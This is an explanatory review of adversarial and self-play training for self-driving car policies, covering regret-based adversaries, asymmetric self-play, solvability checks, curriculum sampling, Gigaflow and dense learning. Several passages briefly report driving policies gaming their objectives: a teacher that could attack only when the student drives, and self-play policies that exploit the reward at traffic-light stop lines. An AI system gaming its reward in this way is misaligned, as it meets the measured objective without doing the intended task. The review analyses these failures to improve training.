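Reinforcement learning works by comparing actions. If a car pins the ego vehicle against a barrier, so that braking, swerving and carrying on all end in a crash after 25 metres and score 20 points, the algorithm has no better action to reinforce. In practice, a reward that counts metres would make the returns differ slightly. If braking leads to a crash after 23 metres and carrying on leads to one after 27, the policy learns to carry on because it covers more distance, even if it is no safer.

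An impossible scenario also stops the objective from distinguishing good policies from bad ones. If one attack gives every policy a return of −5 and no other attack gives a lower return, every policy has a guaranteed return of −5.

Dennis and colleagues observed the effect in a simulated hopping robot, with an adversary that applied forces to its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, they raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own. At full strength, the min-max adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, and it stayed there for the rest of training.

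### Solvable and realistic are different requirements

CAT's traffic prior and SAGE's map rules apply to how the other car moves, but solvability depends on what the ego vehicle can do in response. Drivers sometimes drift into the next lane without looking. If the ego vehicle is alongside, with a barrier on its other side and a car close behind, this ordinary mistake leaves it no escape. The same drift is harmless if the ego vehicle is 20 metres further back. Conversely, a car spinning on the spot 50 metres ahead is unrealistic, but the ego vehicle can easily stop for it.

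*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two limits on what the ego vehicle can survive: the laws of physics and the skill of its controller. It designs attacks that a car could physically escape but that defeat the current controller.

Even the physical limit is easy to misjudge. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 15 metres a second, with braking of 7 metres per second squared, that is 16 metres. If a stationary car appears 12 metres ahead, braking alone can't prevent a crash. But the ego vehicle has 0.8 seconds before it gets there, and accelerating sideways at the same rate would move it

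$$\tfrac12\times7\times0.8^2\approx2.2\text{ metres}$$

which is slightly more than the width of a car. The scenario is therefore solvable, at least in this idealised calculation, if the next lane is free.

Solvability is also a limited guarantee, because the solution can depend on knowing what is about to happen. In the braking and swerving game, each attack is solvable on its own, but a policy that must commit to a response before it can tell the attacks apart isn't guaranteed to handle both well.

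### Regret and PAIRED

Regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own, so an adversary rewarded for regret gains little from impossible attacks. An example adapted from one that Dennis and colleagues use shows why. In the first scenario, another car cuts in, but a good driver can still complete the 60-metre route for 70 points. In the second, if the ego vehicle sets off, a car hits it after 4 metres however it drives. The crash leaves it with 4 − 5 = −1 points, so its best option is to stay parked and score 0.

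| | Avoidable cut-in | Unavoidable hit |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 70 | 0 |
| Return of a half-trained policy | 20 | −1 |
| Regret of the half-trained policy | 50 | 1 |

An adversary that minimises return chooses the unavoidable hit, because its return of −1 is lower than the cut-in's 20. One that maximises regret chooses the cut-in, because the policy could still gain 50 points there.

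Which final policy is better also depends on which of the two criteria is used. A policy that never leaves its parking space scores 0 in both scenarios, while one that always sets off and handles the cut-in scores 70 in one and −1 in the other. Staying parked is better by worst-case return, but setting off is far better by worst-case regret, because its largest regret is 1, compared with 70 for staying parked.

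The difficulty is that nobody usually knows the best achievable return. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent in a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). The protagonist is the policy in training. The antagonist attempts the same environments, and the adversary that builds those environments is on its side. The regret estimate is

$$\text{regret}\approx\max(\text{antagonist's returns})-\text{average}(\text{protagonist's returns})$$

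over several runs in one environment. An impossible environment gains the adversary nothing, because the antagonist fails as well. If the reward includes a bonus for finishing quickly, the adversary does best with the easiest environment that the protagonist fails, since the antagonist earns more there. Difficulty should then rise as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The proof treats the adversary and antagonist as one player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. It assumes that those two have found their best joint response to the protagonist, which separate learning algorithms may not find.

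In maze experiments, the min-max adversary often built mazes with no route to the goal. The test mazes were designed by hand and had long routes to the goal. In the two hardest, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% and 18% of attempts, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained against the min-max adversary. Agents trained on random mazes never reached the goal in either.

PAIRED can still miss useful scenarios. If the antagonist hasn't yet learned to escape a difficult but solvable attack, both agents crash and the estimated regret is zero.

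Even with exact regret, an adversary can get stuck on scenarios where the policy's regret is high but can't fall any further, according to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024). In the braking and swerving game, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret still has a regret of 2.5 against either attack. The adversary would keep choosing those two attacks and would never present a junction where the policy loses 2 points through an easily corrected mistake.

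### A teacher that must pass its own test

Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, apply a similar idea to traffic. Most of the researchers work at Waabi, a self-driving company. In their method, a teacher policy controls the adversarial cars and looks for scenarios in which a student policy crashes. The teacher must also show that it can drive through the same scenario safely itself. Its objective is

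$$R_{teacher}=\underbrace{C_{student}}_{\text{challenging}}-\underbrace{C_{teacher}}_{\text{solvable}}+\beta\,\underbrace{(I_{teacher}+I_{student})}_{\text{realistic}}$$

C_student is the expected number of the student's cars that crash under the teacher's attack. C_teacher is the expected number of cars that crash when the teacher drives every car in the scene. I measures how likely each run would be in recorded traffic, on a logarithmic scale, and β sets the weight of realism. The student maximises −C_student + βI_student, which rewards it for avoiding crashes and driving realistically.

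Leaving realism aside, the teacher earns 1 point for an attack that the student fails and the teacher passes, and 0 for a harmless attack. If the attack is impossible to avoid, one student car crashes in the first run, but in the second run the teacher controls both the attacking car and its victim, so two crashes count against it. The total is 1 − 2 = −1, which is lower than the score for a harmless attack.

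The teacher could exploit this rule by attacking hard when the student is driving, then making the adversarial cars give way when it drives the victim car itself. To prevent this, the researchers record the adversarial cars' actions in one of the two runs and replay them in the other, so both drivers face the same attack. They also split the teacher into an adversary and a demonstrator. The demonstrator has the same kind of network as the student, and neither has information about which car the adversary is targeting.

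#### What the equilibrium theorem covers

Zhang, Biswas and colleagues prove that once neither side can improve alone, the student fails a solvable scenario only if every solution is much less realistic than the failure:

$$I_{solution}<I_{failure}-\frac1\beta$$

At β = 0.5, for example, a solution would have to be about seven times less likely in ordinary traffic than the crash itself.

The proof has two steps. First, the teacher's own driving cannot earn more than the student's at equilibrium, because the student could then improve by copying it. Second, if the student still failed a scenario that had a realistic solution, the teacher could earn more by switching to it, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

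The theorem assumes that policies can represent any behaviour and that training reaches equilibrium. It covers only failures that are more realistic, by at least 1/(2β) on the logarithmic scale, than those the teacher produces at equilibrium, so it can exclude rare and strange dangers.

#### Results against adversarial and real-data training

The researchers trained policies on more than 1,000 highway recordings. They tested the policies on highway traffic and on more than 100 hand-designed dangerous scenarios, such as aggressive cut-ins and hard braking by the car ahead. For an adversarial comparison, they adapted KING, which adjusts other cars' paths step by step until they cause a collision.

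| Training method | Crash rate, dangerous scenarios | Crash rate, highway recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded drivers | 40.4% | 1.9% |
| Imitation with a penalty for collisions | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| KING | 12.7% | 1.4% |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.2% | 0.0% |

The lead over KING in dangerous scenarios is only about five scenarios in 100. The comparison also changes several things at once, since KING lacks the teacher's solvability test and its learned sense of realism. Versions of the teacher with parts removed give clearer evidence:

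| Teacher | Crash rate, dangerous scenarios | Crash rate, highway recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.78% | 0.00% |
| No solvability term | 2.14% | 1.75% |
| No realism terms | 18.62% | 2.33% |
| No replay rule or split teacher | 1.3% | 0.29% |

Without the solvability term, the student crashed less in dangerous scenarios but more in ordinary traffic. The researchers describe this student as overly cautious, with extreme and unnecessary evasive manoeuvres. Removing the replay rule and the split teacher had a similar effect, because the teacher then overestimated how solvable its attacks were. A researcher who tested only on dangerous scenarios would therefore have preferred to train on unsolvable attacks and would have missed the harm to ordinary driving.

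Zhang, Biswas and colleagues also used the trained teacher to generate training data for two complete driving systems that perceive traffic through simulated laser scans. One system detects each car as a separate object, while the other estimates which parts of the road are occupied.

| Training data | Goal reached, object system | Crash rate, object system | Goal reached, occupancy system | Crash rate, occupancy system |
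|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway recordings | 40.2% | 58.3% | 31.2% | 52.3% |
| KING | 83.1% | 6.2% | 38.7% | 50.9% |
| Asymmetric self-play | 92.6% | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% |

In the dangerous scenarios, the gains are large, particularly over training on recordings alone. On ordinary highways, however, the occupancy system covered 35% less distance after training on the teacher's scenarios than after training on recordings, so solvable attacks can evidently make a system too cautious as well.

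### Retraining the generator on an expert's labels

AlignADV, which Mei and colleagues introduced in June 2026, checks solvability before policy training begins. It starts from the same forecasting model as CAT and tests the candidate attacks with a rule-based expert driver that knows exactly where every other car will go. A candidate counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.

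The researchers then retrain the generator by preference learning, preferring a solvable path to an unsolvable one from the same scene. They leave out scenes where the expert passes every candidate. If the expert fails them all, they prefer the path that lets it get further along the route.

Retraining reduced the number of unsolvable candidates from 606 to 20 and raised the solvability rate from 96.05% to 99.87%. Both rates imply a total of 15,360 candidates, or 32 for each of the 480 scenes used for training and testing. The figures therefore probably include scenes the researchers used to tune the generator, and may overstate its success in new places. The attacks stayed about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds before and after retraining. In the published examples, a car that rammed the ego vehicle from the next lane before retraining cut in aggressively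 ahead of it afterward.

Only 4% of candidates were unsolvable before selection. The share of unsolvable attacks in actual training was probably higher, because CAT selects the candidates most likely to hit the ego vehicle.

Mei and colleagues trained policies with CAT's original generator and with the retrained one. They also combined the retrained generator with several ways of choosing scenarios. The table gives averages with the spread between seeds.

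| Generator and choice of scenarios | Crash rate, ordinary scenes | Route completion, ordinary scenes | Crash rate, adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, random | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% ± 1.53 | 35.77% ± 1.95 |
| Retrained, random | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% ± 1.14 | 33.27% ± 1.34 |
| Retrained, static difficulty | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 74.47% ± 2.44 | 35.50% ± 4.37 |
| Retrained, past results | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 77.13% ± 0.69 | 34.97% ± 1.85 |
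| Retrained, predicted failures | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% ± 1.54 | 31.37% ± 3.51 |

With random selection, the retrained generator lowered the crash rate in ordinary scenes by 1.2 percentage points, or about one crash in the 98 test scenes. That is less than half the spread between its own seeds. In adversarial scenes the crash rate fell by 2.5 points, somewhat more than the spread between seeds for either generator. If each average comes from five seeds, as in the ADV-0 experiments, the two reductions are about 0.9 and 2.4 standard errors. Route completion in ordinary scenes improved by 2.5 standard errors, which is more convincing than the fall in crashes there. This fits the idea that unsolvable attacks mainly make policies too cautious.

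AlignADV's savings in training time are harder to interpret. With random selection, the retrained generator brought the ordinary crash rate below 16% after about 693,000 steps, compared with 950,000 for CAT. But CAT's final rate was 15.95%, so the 16% threshold is almost exactly where CAT levelled off, and a slightly higher threshold could have given a much smaller saving.

### Choosing scenarios that the policy will probably fail

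AlignADV's sampler predicts the current policy's probability of success, p, in each stored scenario and gives the scenario a weight of 1 − p. A scenario with a predicted success rate of 20% has a weight of 0.8 and comes up 16 times as often as one with a rate of 95%. The prediction is based on the policy's actions in 149 standard situations and the actions it would take at moments from an earlier run through the scenario. The sampler updates the weights every 25,000 training steps. The predictions were 73% accurate overall and 88.5% accurate for the tenth of cases with the highest predicted chance of failure.

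The sampler reduced the crash rate in ordinary scenes to 11.80%, about three points below each of the other sampling methods. If the results come from five seeds, that is 2.1 standard errors below random selection and 3.3 below a sampler based on past results. In adversarial scenes, the sampler's crash rate was 31.37% with a spread of 3.5 points, so its 1.9-point advantage over random selection could easily be chance. Sampling by static difficulty or by past results did worse than random selection in those scenes.

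Such a sampler needs solvable scenarios. An impossible one always has a success rate of zero, so it keeps the maximum weight of 1 however much the policy improves. Suppose the policy succeeds in 90% of solvable scenarios and the predictor is always right. Solvable scenarios then have an average weight of 0.1. If 3.95% of the library were unsolvable, as with the original candidates, those scenarios would take up

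$$\frac{3.95\times1}{3.95\times1+96.05\times0.1}\approx29\%$$

of the training episodes. At the retrained generator's rate of 0.13%, they would take up only 1.3%. The published comparison uses the retrained generator with every sampler, so it doesn't measure how badly predicted failures would have worked without it.

An experiment in *No Regrets* supports this concern. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots to find their way through obstacles and also tried weighting environments by 1 − p. This weighting worked as well as their best method when they restricted training to solvable environments, but performed poorly without the restriction because it favoured environments that no robot could solve.

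Their own method ranks environments by

$$\text{learnability}=p(1-p)$$

which is highest when the policy succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Impossible environments therefore drop out without an expert to identify them. The cost is that a solvable scenario in which the policy has never yet succeeded drops out as well, while AlignADV would give it the highest weight.

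The same researchers found that two common estimates of regret, designed for choosing environments, were poor guides to learnability and often picked environments that the robot had already mastered. The evidence is more favourable in driving. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) used both regret and learnability scores to choose among recorded Waymo scenarios, and no single score was best at every scale. With 10,000 scenarios, a regret estimate based on the best return so far reduced the experience needed for a 99% success rate by more than 55%, compared with random selection. With 80,000 scenarios, choosing by learnability reduced it by 72%.

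### What an expert's failure proves

A scenario is solvable if AlignADV's expert completes it safely, but the expert's failure doesn't prove that no solution exists. The expert steers only to stay in its lane, never to avoid an obstacle. It brakes when it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates when a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. In the earlier example of a stationary car 12 metres ahead, it would crash, and AlignADV would label a solvable scenario unsolvable.

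Some of the 606 rejected candidates may therefore have been solvable by steering. Retraining makes the generator avoid such scenarios, so the driving policy may get less practice at the manoeuvre the expert lacks. The route requirement can cause similar errors. If an expert stops safely behind a blockage halfway along the route, it avoids the crash, but its run still counts as a failure.

Because the expert knows the future, AlignADV can also make the opposite error and accept an attack that a driver who can only react could not escape. The expert can start braking before the other car gives any sign of what it will do, but a real policy has to wait for one. The teacher's demonstrator in asymmetric self-play is a fairer test in this respect because it has the same kind of information as the student. But it is still learning, so early in training it probably fails to survive many attacks that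 a better driver could.

Mei and colleagues suggest using several more capable experts in future. These would find more solutions, but a scenario that all of them fail could still be solvable. Proving that a crash is unavoidable requires showing that no combination of braking and steering could prevent it.

ScenePilot's physical test attempts this by comparing the available space with the limits of braking and sideways movement. In simulation, Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned a simple controller on attacks that passed this test. Its average crash rate on unfamiliar routes fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after fine-tuning on attacks from ChatScene, which more often put the car in situations where a crash was physically unavoidable. The advantage came mainly from lane changes and unprotected left turns. ChatScene gave better results for obstacles on the road, so solvability was not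 the only factor. The test is also an approximation that treats forward and sideways movement separately.

*SaFeR* (2026) instead trains a network to estimate in which situations the best possible driver could still avoid a collision. This removes the dependence on one expert's habits, but an error in the estimate can mislabel a scenario as solvable or unsolvable.

The share of crashes that seem avoidable depends heavily on the test and the driver. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, at some moment shortly before it, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. By this measure, 40% of the crashes its generator caused were avoidable when the simulator's built-in controller was driving, compared with 84% when a learned driving system was driving in the same set-up. The learned system probably also crashed in easier situations.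 AlignADV's starting figure of 96% is not comparable with either, because it covers all candidate paths, including many that might never have hit the ego vehicle.

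## Tests on real traffic records and training without a dedicated adversary

Most of the tests so far measure how well a policy handles attacks made by a generator. Recordings of dangerous situations between human drivers are a fairer test, because none of the training methods were used to create them. On the 100 hard recordings that Stoler and colleagues selected, training with CAT made no difference to the crash rate. A similar test in the ADV-0 experiments had more encouraging but mixed results.

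### Dangerous scenes from the Waymo recordings

For this test, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* uses Waymo recordings held back from training. The researchers searched them for four kinds of scene:

- a time to collision below 0.4 seconds
- a post-encroachment time below 1 second (the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there)
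- braking harder than 4 metres per second squared, or a jerk above 4 metres per second cubed (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes)
- paths that are rare in the data

Post-encroachment time identifies close calls that time to collision can miss. If one car clears a junction half a second before another crosses its path, the two may never have been on a collision course, but a small delay to the first car would have caused a crash.

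The researchers tested the policies in these scenes with non-reactive traffic, which repeats its recorded movements, and with reactive traffic, which responds to the ego vehicle. The table gives averages over the four kinds of scene. Time to collision is the shortest value in each episode, and higher values are safer.

| Training traffic | Near misses, reactive | Near misses, non-reactive | Time to collision, reactive | Time to collision, non-reactive | Mean jerk, reactive |
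|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 89.5% | 85.1% | 0.59 s | 0.98 s | 2.78 |
| Rule-based attacks | 74.5% | 68.8% | 0.86 s | 1.60 s | 2.13 |
| CAT | 83.0% | 75.4% | 0.83 s | 1.42 s | 1.88 |
| ADV-0 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 0.99 s | 1.53 s | 1.65 |

ADV-0's policies had the fewest near misses in both kinds of traffic and drove the most smoothly. In reactive traffic, their near-miss rate was almost 20 percentage points below CAT's, several times the reported spread of four to six points. Training against ADV-0 therefore also helps outside generated attacks, at least in simulation.

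Near-miss rates exceed 60% because of the choice of scenes. The study counts a time to collision below one second as a near miss, so a recorded driver whose time to collision fell below 0.4 seconds also had a near miss.

In non-reactive traffic, policies trained on rule-based attacks kept a slightly longer time to collision than those trained with ADV-0, 1.60 seconds compared with 1.53. The spread for the rule-based group was 0.54 seconds, so the two are effectively tied. More surprisingly, the rule-based group had fewer near misses than the CAT group in both kinds of traffic, although CAT regenerates its attacks against the current policy. Caution may explain part of this, because a car that hangs back keeps a longer time to collision, and the rule-based group covered less of the route than the CAT group in the same study's ordinary recordings. The summary of results for the dangerous scenes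 includes neither speed nor route completion, so it doesn't show whether the group was also more cautious there.

The near-miss rate also leaves out crashes, so it doesn't measure safety on its own. An encounter counts as a near miss only if the vehicles don't touch, which means a policy can lower its rate by crashing instead. A policy with 60 near misses and 25 crashes in 100 episodes scores better on this measure than one with 70 near misses and 10 crashes. This probably doesn't account for ADV-0's lead, because its policies also kept a longer time to collision than CAT's and had the lowest crash rate in ordinary recordings, at 15.9%.

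#### Records are not road tests

All of this took place in the MetaDrive simulator. The researchers reconstructed the scenes from recordings, and no policy drove a real car.

Neither kind of traffic fully recreates the original danger. Non-reactive cars replay movements that were timed around the human driver, not the policy. Reactive cars respond to the policy, but they may no longer make the movement that made the scene dangerous. For example, a driver who cut in on the real road might wait in the simulation. Every group had a shorter time to collision in reactive traffic, perhaps because reactive cars tend to queue near the ego vehicle, while replayed cars drive away.

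The recordings probably contain very few crashes, as in the scenes that Zhang and colleagues used. The test therefore mostly covers dangers that human drivers handled without crashing, and leaves out many of the worst ones.

ADV-0's advantage over log replay is unlikely to come from a difference in the amount of training, since both groups of policies learned from the same scenes. But training with ADV-0 included many more movements per scene, so the advantage could come from targeting the policy's weaknesses, from the extra variety, or from both. Training methods without a dedicated adversary help to separate these explanations.

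### Self-play with a trillion steps

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars, and each tries to reach its own destination. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. Under the test of swapping policies halfway through training, self-play counts as regeneration, since a different policy would produce different traffic. However, no car gains anything from making another one crash. (Asymmetric self-play, in which a teacher looks for a student's failures, does have an adversary.)

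*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Apple trained a driving policy through self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians all use the same neural network, which has only six million parameters. They travel between random points on one of eight artificial maps, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors. The researchers used no recorded driving and scripted no dangerous scenarios.

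If every copy drove carefully, the policy would have little practice with reckless drivers. Gigaflow avoids this by giving each road user different priorities. The reward of road user i is roughly

$$R_i=\sum_k w_{i,k}\,r_k$$

where each r is one part of the reward, such as reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying red lights or driving smoothly. The weights w are random and differ between road users. A driver with a low weight on red lights will often run them, and a few drivers are even willing to drive against the traffic. Each one knows its own weights but not anyone else's. A policy approaching a green light therefore has to allow for a car that ignores the red one, although nobody designed that encounter as an attack.

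Most driving becomes uneventful as the policy improves, so Gigaflow discards up to 80% of its experience before each update. It estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse things turned out than the network predicted, and drops the actions whose advantage is close to zero. If all the useful moments survive the filter, they become up to five times as common in the data. The filter therefore adapts the training data to the current policy, even though no generator targets that policy's weaknesses.

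A full run takes just under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It covers 1.6 billion kilometres and more than a trillion steps, about a million times as many as a typical training run with CAT. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the full run.

#### Performance in unfamiliar traffic

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best previous system on each. CARLA has long routes with hand-designed hazards. nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from real recordings, and a rule-based controller drives the other cars.

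In 44,097 Waymax scenes, the policy had 187 collisions, a rate of 0.4%. The researchers examined every collision and judged 104 unavoidable because of the other cars' behaviour, such as swerving straight into the ego vehicle. In another 78, the ego vehicle was already touching something, usually a pedestrian, when the scene began. The remaining five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the researchers attributed none of them to an error by the policy.

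Judging collisions by blame is a lenient way to compare self-play with adversarial training, which is supposed to teach a policy to avoid crashes when others make mistakes. Two of the nuPlan collisions happened because another road user disobeyed a traffic light, and a more defensive driver might have avoided them. The 0.4% also can't be compared with CAT's crash rates, because those come from tests in MetaDrive, where many of the other cars don't react at all.

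The researchers also staged a few hazards. The policy changed lane to avoid an aggressive cut-in, and it briefly entered the oncoming lane to escape an accelerating tailgater. It learned to handle both of these attacks, the same two used in the braking and swerving game, without an adversary. But these were single demonstrations, and the researchers did not search for the attack the policy would handle worst.

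The policy also averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than three million kilometres, between incidents in one of the paper's tests. All the other drivers in that test were copies of the policy set to prioritise safety, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it would crash among human drivers.

The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so it doesn't have to recognise them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the approach to cameras. One policy first learns by self-play from positions and speeds for 25 billion steps. A second policy, which sees only simulated images, then learns to copy the actions the first would take. In one comparison, self-play directly from images took about 3,000 times as many steps as this method to reach the same driving score.

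### Variety against sheer amount of training

Gigaflow's skills appeared gradually. The researchers tracked them in a test where several lanes of traffic have to merge into one:

| Training steps | Behaviour at the bottleneck |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Cars avoid collisions but can't merge across several lanes |
| 10 billion | Cars in the far lane sometimes merge |
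| 100 billion | All cars get through reliably |

A harder test, in which three streams of traffic merge without traffic lights, took a trillion steps to master. The amount of training matters. A million-step run with CAT has a hundredth of the steps in the first row of the table, though it reuses its data more and has only one car to control. Some weaknesses that an adversary finds in such a policy may come from too little training, and longer training would remove these even without an adversary.

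But the runs in that test all had the same random priorities, so they can't show whether the amount of training would have been enough without the variety. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) addresses this more directly. It trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals. Policies trained with a simple reward almost never caused a collision among copies of themselves, however long they had trained. They did much worse among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, and more training did not close the gap.

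This is the self-play version of overfitting to one adversary. The copies share habits, such as when to give way, and the policy comes to depend on those habits. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* argues that Gigaflow's random priorities solve the problem by exposing the policy to many driving styles. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's own runs were a tenth as long as Gigaflow's.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope eventually to put one on the road. They borrowed Gigaflow's ideas, including the varied rewards, but their policies fell short of its results on CARLA and Waymax. One likely reason is that the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. The policies also ignored stop signs and found ways to exploit the reward at traffic-light stop lines. Varied rewards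 evidently don't guarantee that a policy learns to expect uncooperative drivers. The researchers name scale as one of the main remaining challenges.

Training against an adversary directly corrects a policy's tendency to place too much trust in other drivers, because the adversary never cooperates. However, it can also make the policy too cautious, as happened with some policies trained on implausible attacks. Self-play can also depart from human driving in less obvious ways. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that simply maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people, and it adds a reward for driving as a model of human traffic would.

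*DriveZero* (2026) compares self-play with training in ordinary traffic, keeping most other things the same. In ordinary traffic, the policy controlled only the ego vehicle, and the other cars followed recordings or the Intelligent Driver Model. In self-play, it also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. Both versions used more than 900,000 training samples. The self-play policies averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 over six tests, about the same as the policy trained in ordinary traffic, even though the self-play policies had twice as many training updates. Random perturbations and data augmentation, which add other kinds of variety, did not raise the average either.

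With that much data, traffic that followed the policy had no consistent advantage over traffic that didn't. This fits the suspicion that regeneration helps on the usual benchmark partly because 400 scenes are so few. But the six tests may not contain enough hostile driving to reveal a difference, and neither version included an adversary.

### Training on the hardest recordings

A developer with a large collection of recordings can also train mainly on the difficult ones. Mei and colleagues trace this approach to Bronstein and colleagues, who gave each scenario a difficulty score and used it to decide the order of training. The score doesn't change as the policy learns, so this is still training on a fixed set of scenarios.

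Real close calls have two advantages over generated attacks. The other driver's movement is realistic because a person made it, and the scenario is solvable because the recorded driver got through it. The supply is limited, but the hardest 1% of the Waymo dataset would still contain about 1,000 segments, more than twice the usual 400 training scenes.

There is little evidence on whether fixed scores work. Mei and colleagues found sampling by static difficulty no better than random sampling, but their library was small and included generated attacks as well as recordings. Koprulu and colleagues had more success with a larger collection of recorded scenarios, but their scores changed with the policy's progress. The difference suggests that a scenario's usefulness depends on what the policy can already do, which favours adaptation. Resampling recordings provides that adaptation without an adversary.

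The ADV-0 experiments could have included a group of policies trained on dangerous recordings and tested on other dangerous recordings. This would show whether a policy learns anything from an adversary that it would not learn from well-chosen recordings of real driving. The log-replay group is a weak substitute because it trained on the ordinary mix of scenes.

### Stalled progress and dense learning

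Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University start from a different problem, the tendency of safety improvements to stall. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), they attribute this to the extreme rarity of dangerous events among all the situations a car can meet. The rarity gets worse as a policy becomes safer, since after a tenfold improvement it takes ten times as many trips to produce one failure.

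In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Liu describes another obstacle, the "seesaw problem". Developers find a weakness, simulate variations of it and train until the weakness disappears. Later, another side of the same problem or a new problem emerges.

This cycle resembles regeneration done slowly and by hand. Each round of training targets the current system's failures, yet overall safety can stop improving, just as the policy in the braking and swerving game got stuck. Targeting a policy's weaknesses therefore doesn't guarantee progress, whether engineers or a generator do it.

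The group's remedy, dense learning, changes which data the system learns from. It grew out of a method for testing cars. That method cuts out the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light (University of Michigan Engineering, 2023). The university says the method reduced the distance needed for testing by 99.9%. Tsinghua University presents the newer research as a step from using AI to test AI to using AI to train it. Feng, Zhu and colleagues published this research in *Nature Communications* in 2026 as *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning*.

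Its main change is to train on near misses as well as crashes. According to University of Michigan Engineering, near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. A million episodes with a single crash would contain roughly a thousand near misses, so the system still has examples to learn from even when it rarely fails.

A crash shows the policy what went wrong but not what would have worked. The record of a near miss contains at least one successful response, although some of those escapes may have been luck. Every near miss is also solvable by definition, so no expert driver needs to check it. Mei and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that unsolvable scenarios harm route completion and efficiency in normal traffic.

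Gigaflow's filter is similar in that both methods concentrate on informative moments, whether or not a crash followed. An adversary creates more of these moments, but there are other ways to get them.

The Michigan group tested dense learning at Mcity, the university's test facility for self-driving cars, and reports a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance. The result is valuable because it is the only one here from outside a purely simulated setting, but it is hard to interpret because the university's announcement doesn't define safety performance or name the system used for comparison. The test also may not have involved real traffic, since the group's 2023 work at Mcity included a virtual-reality test run in which at least part of what the car encountered was simulated.

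According to the announcement, the gain came from combining near misses with failures. If that is right, the selection of data contributed more to the gain than the adversary or the amount of driving did. Confirming this would require comparing dense learning with a generator such as ADV-0, using the same simulated traffic and the same number of training steps.
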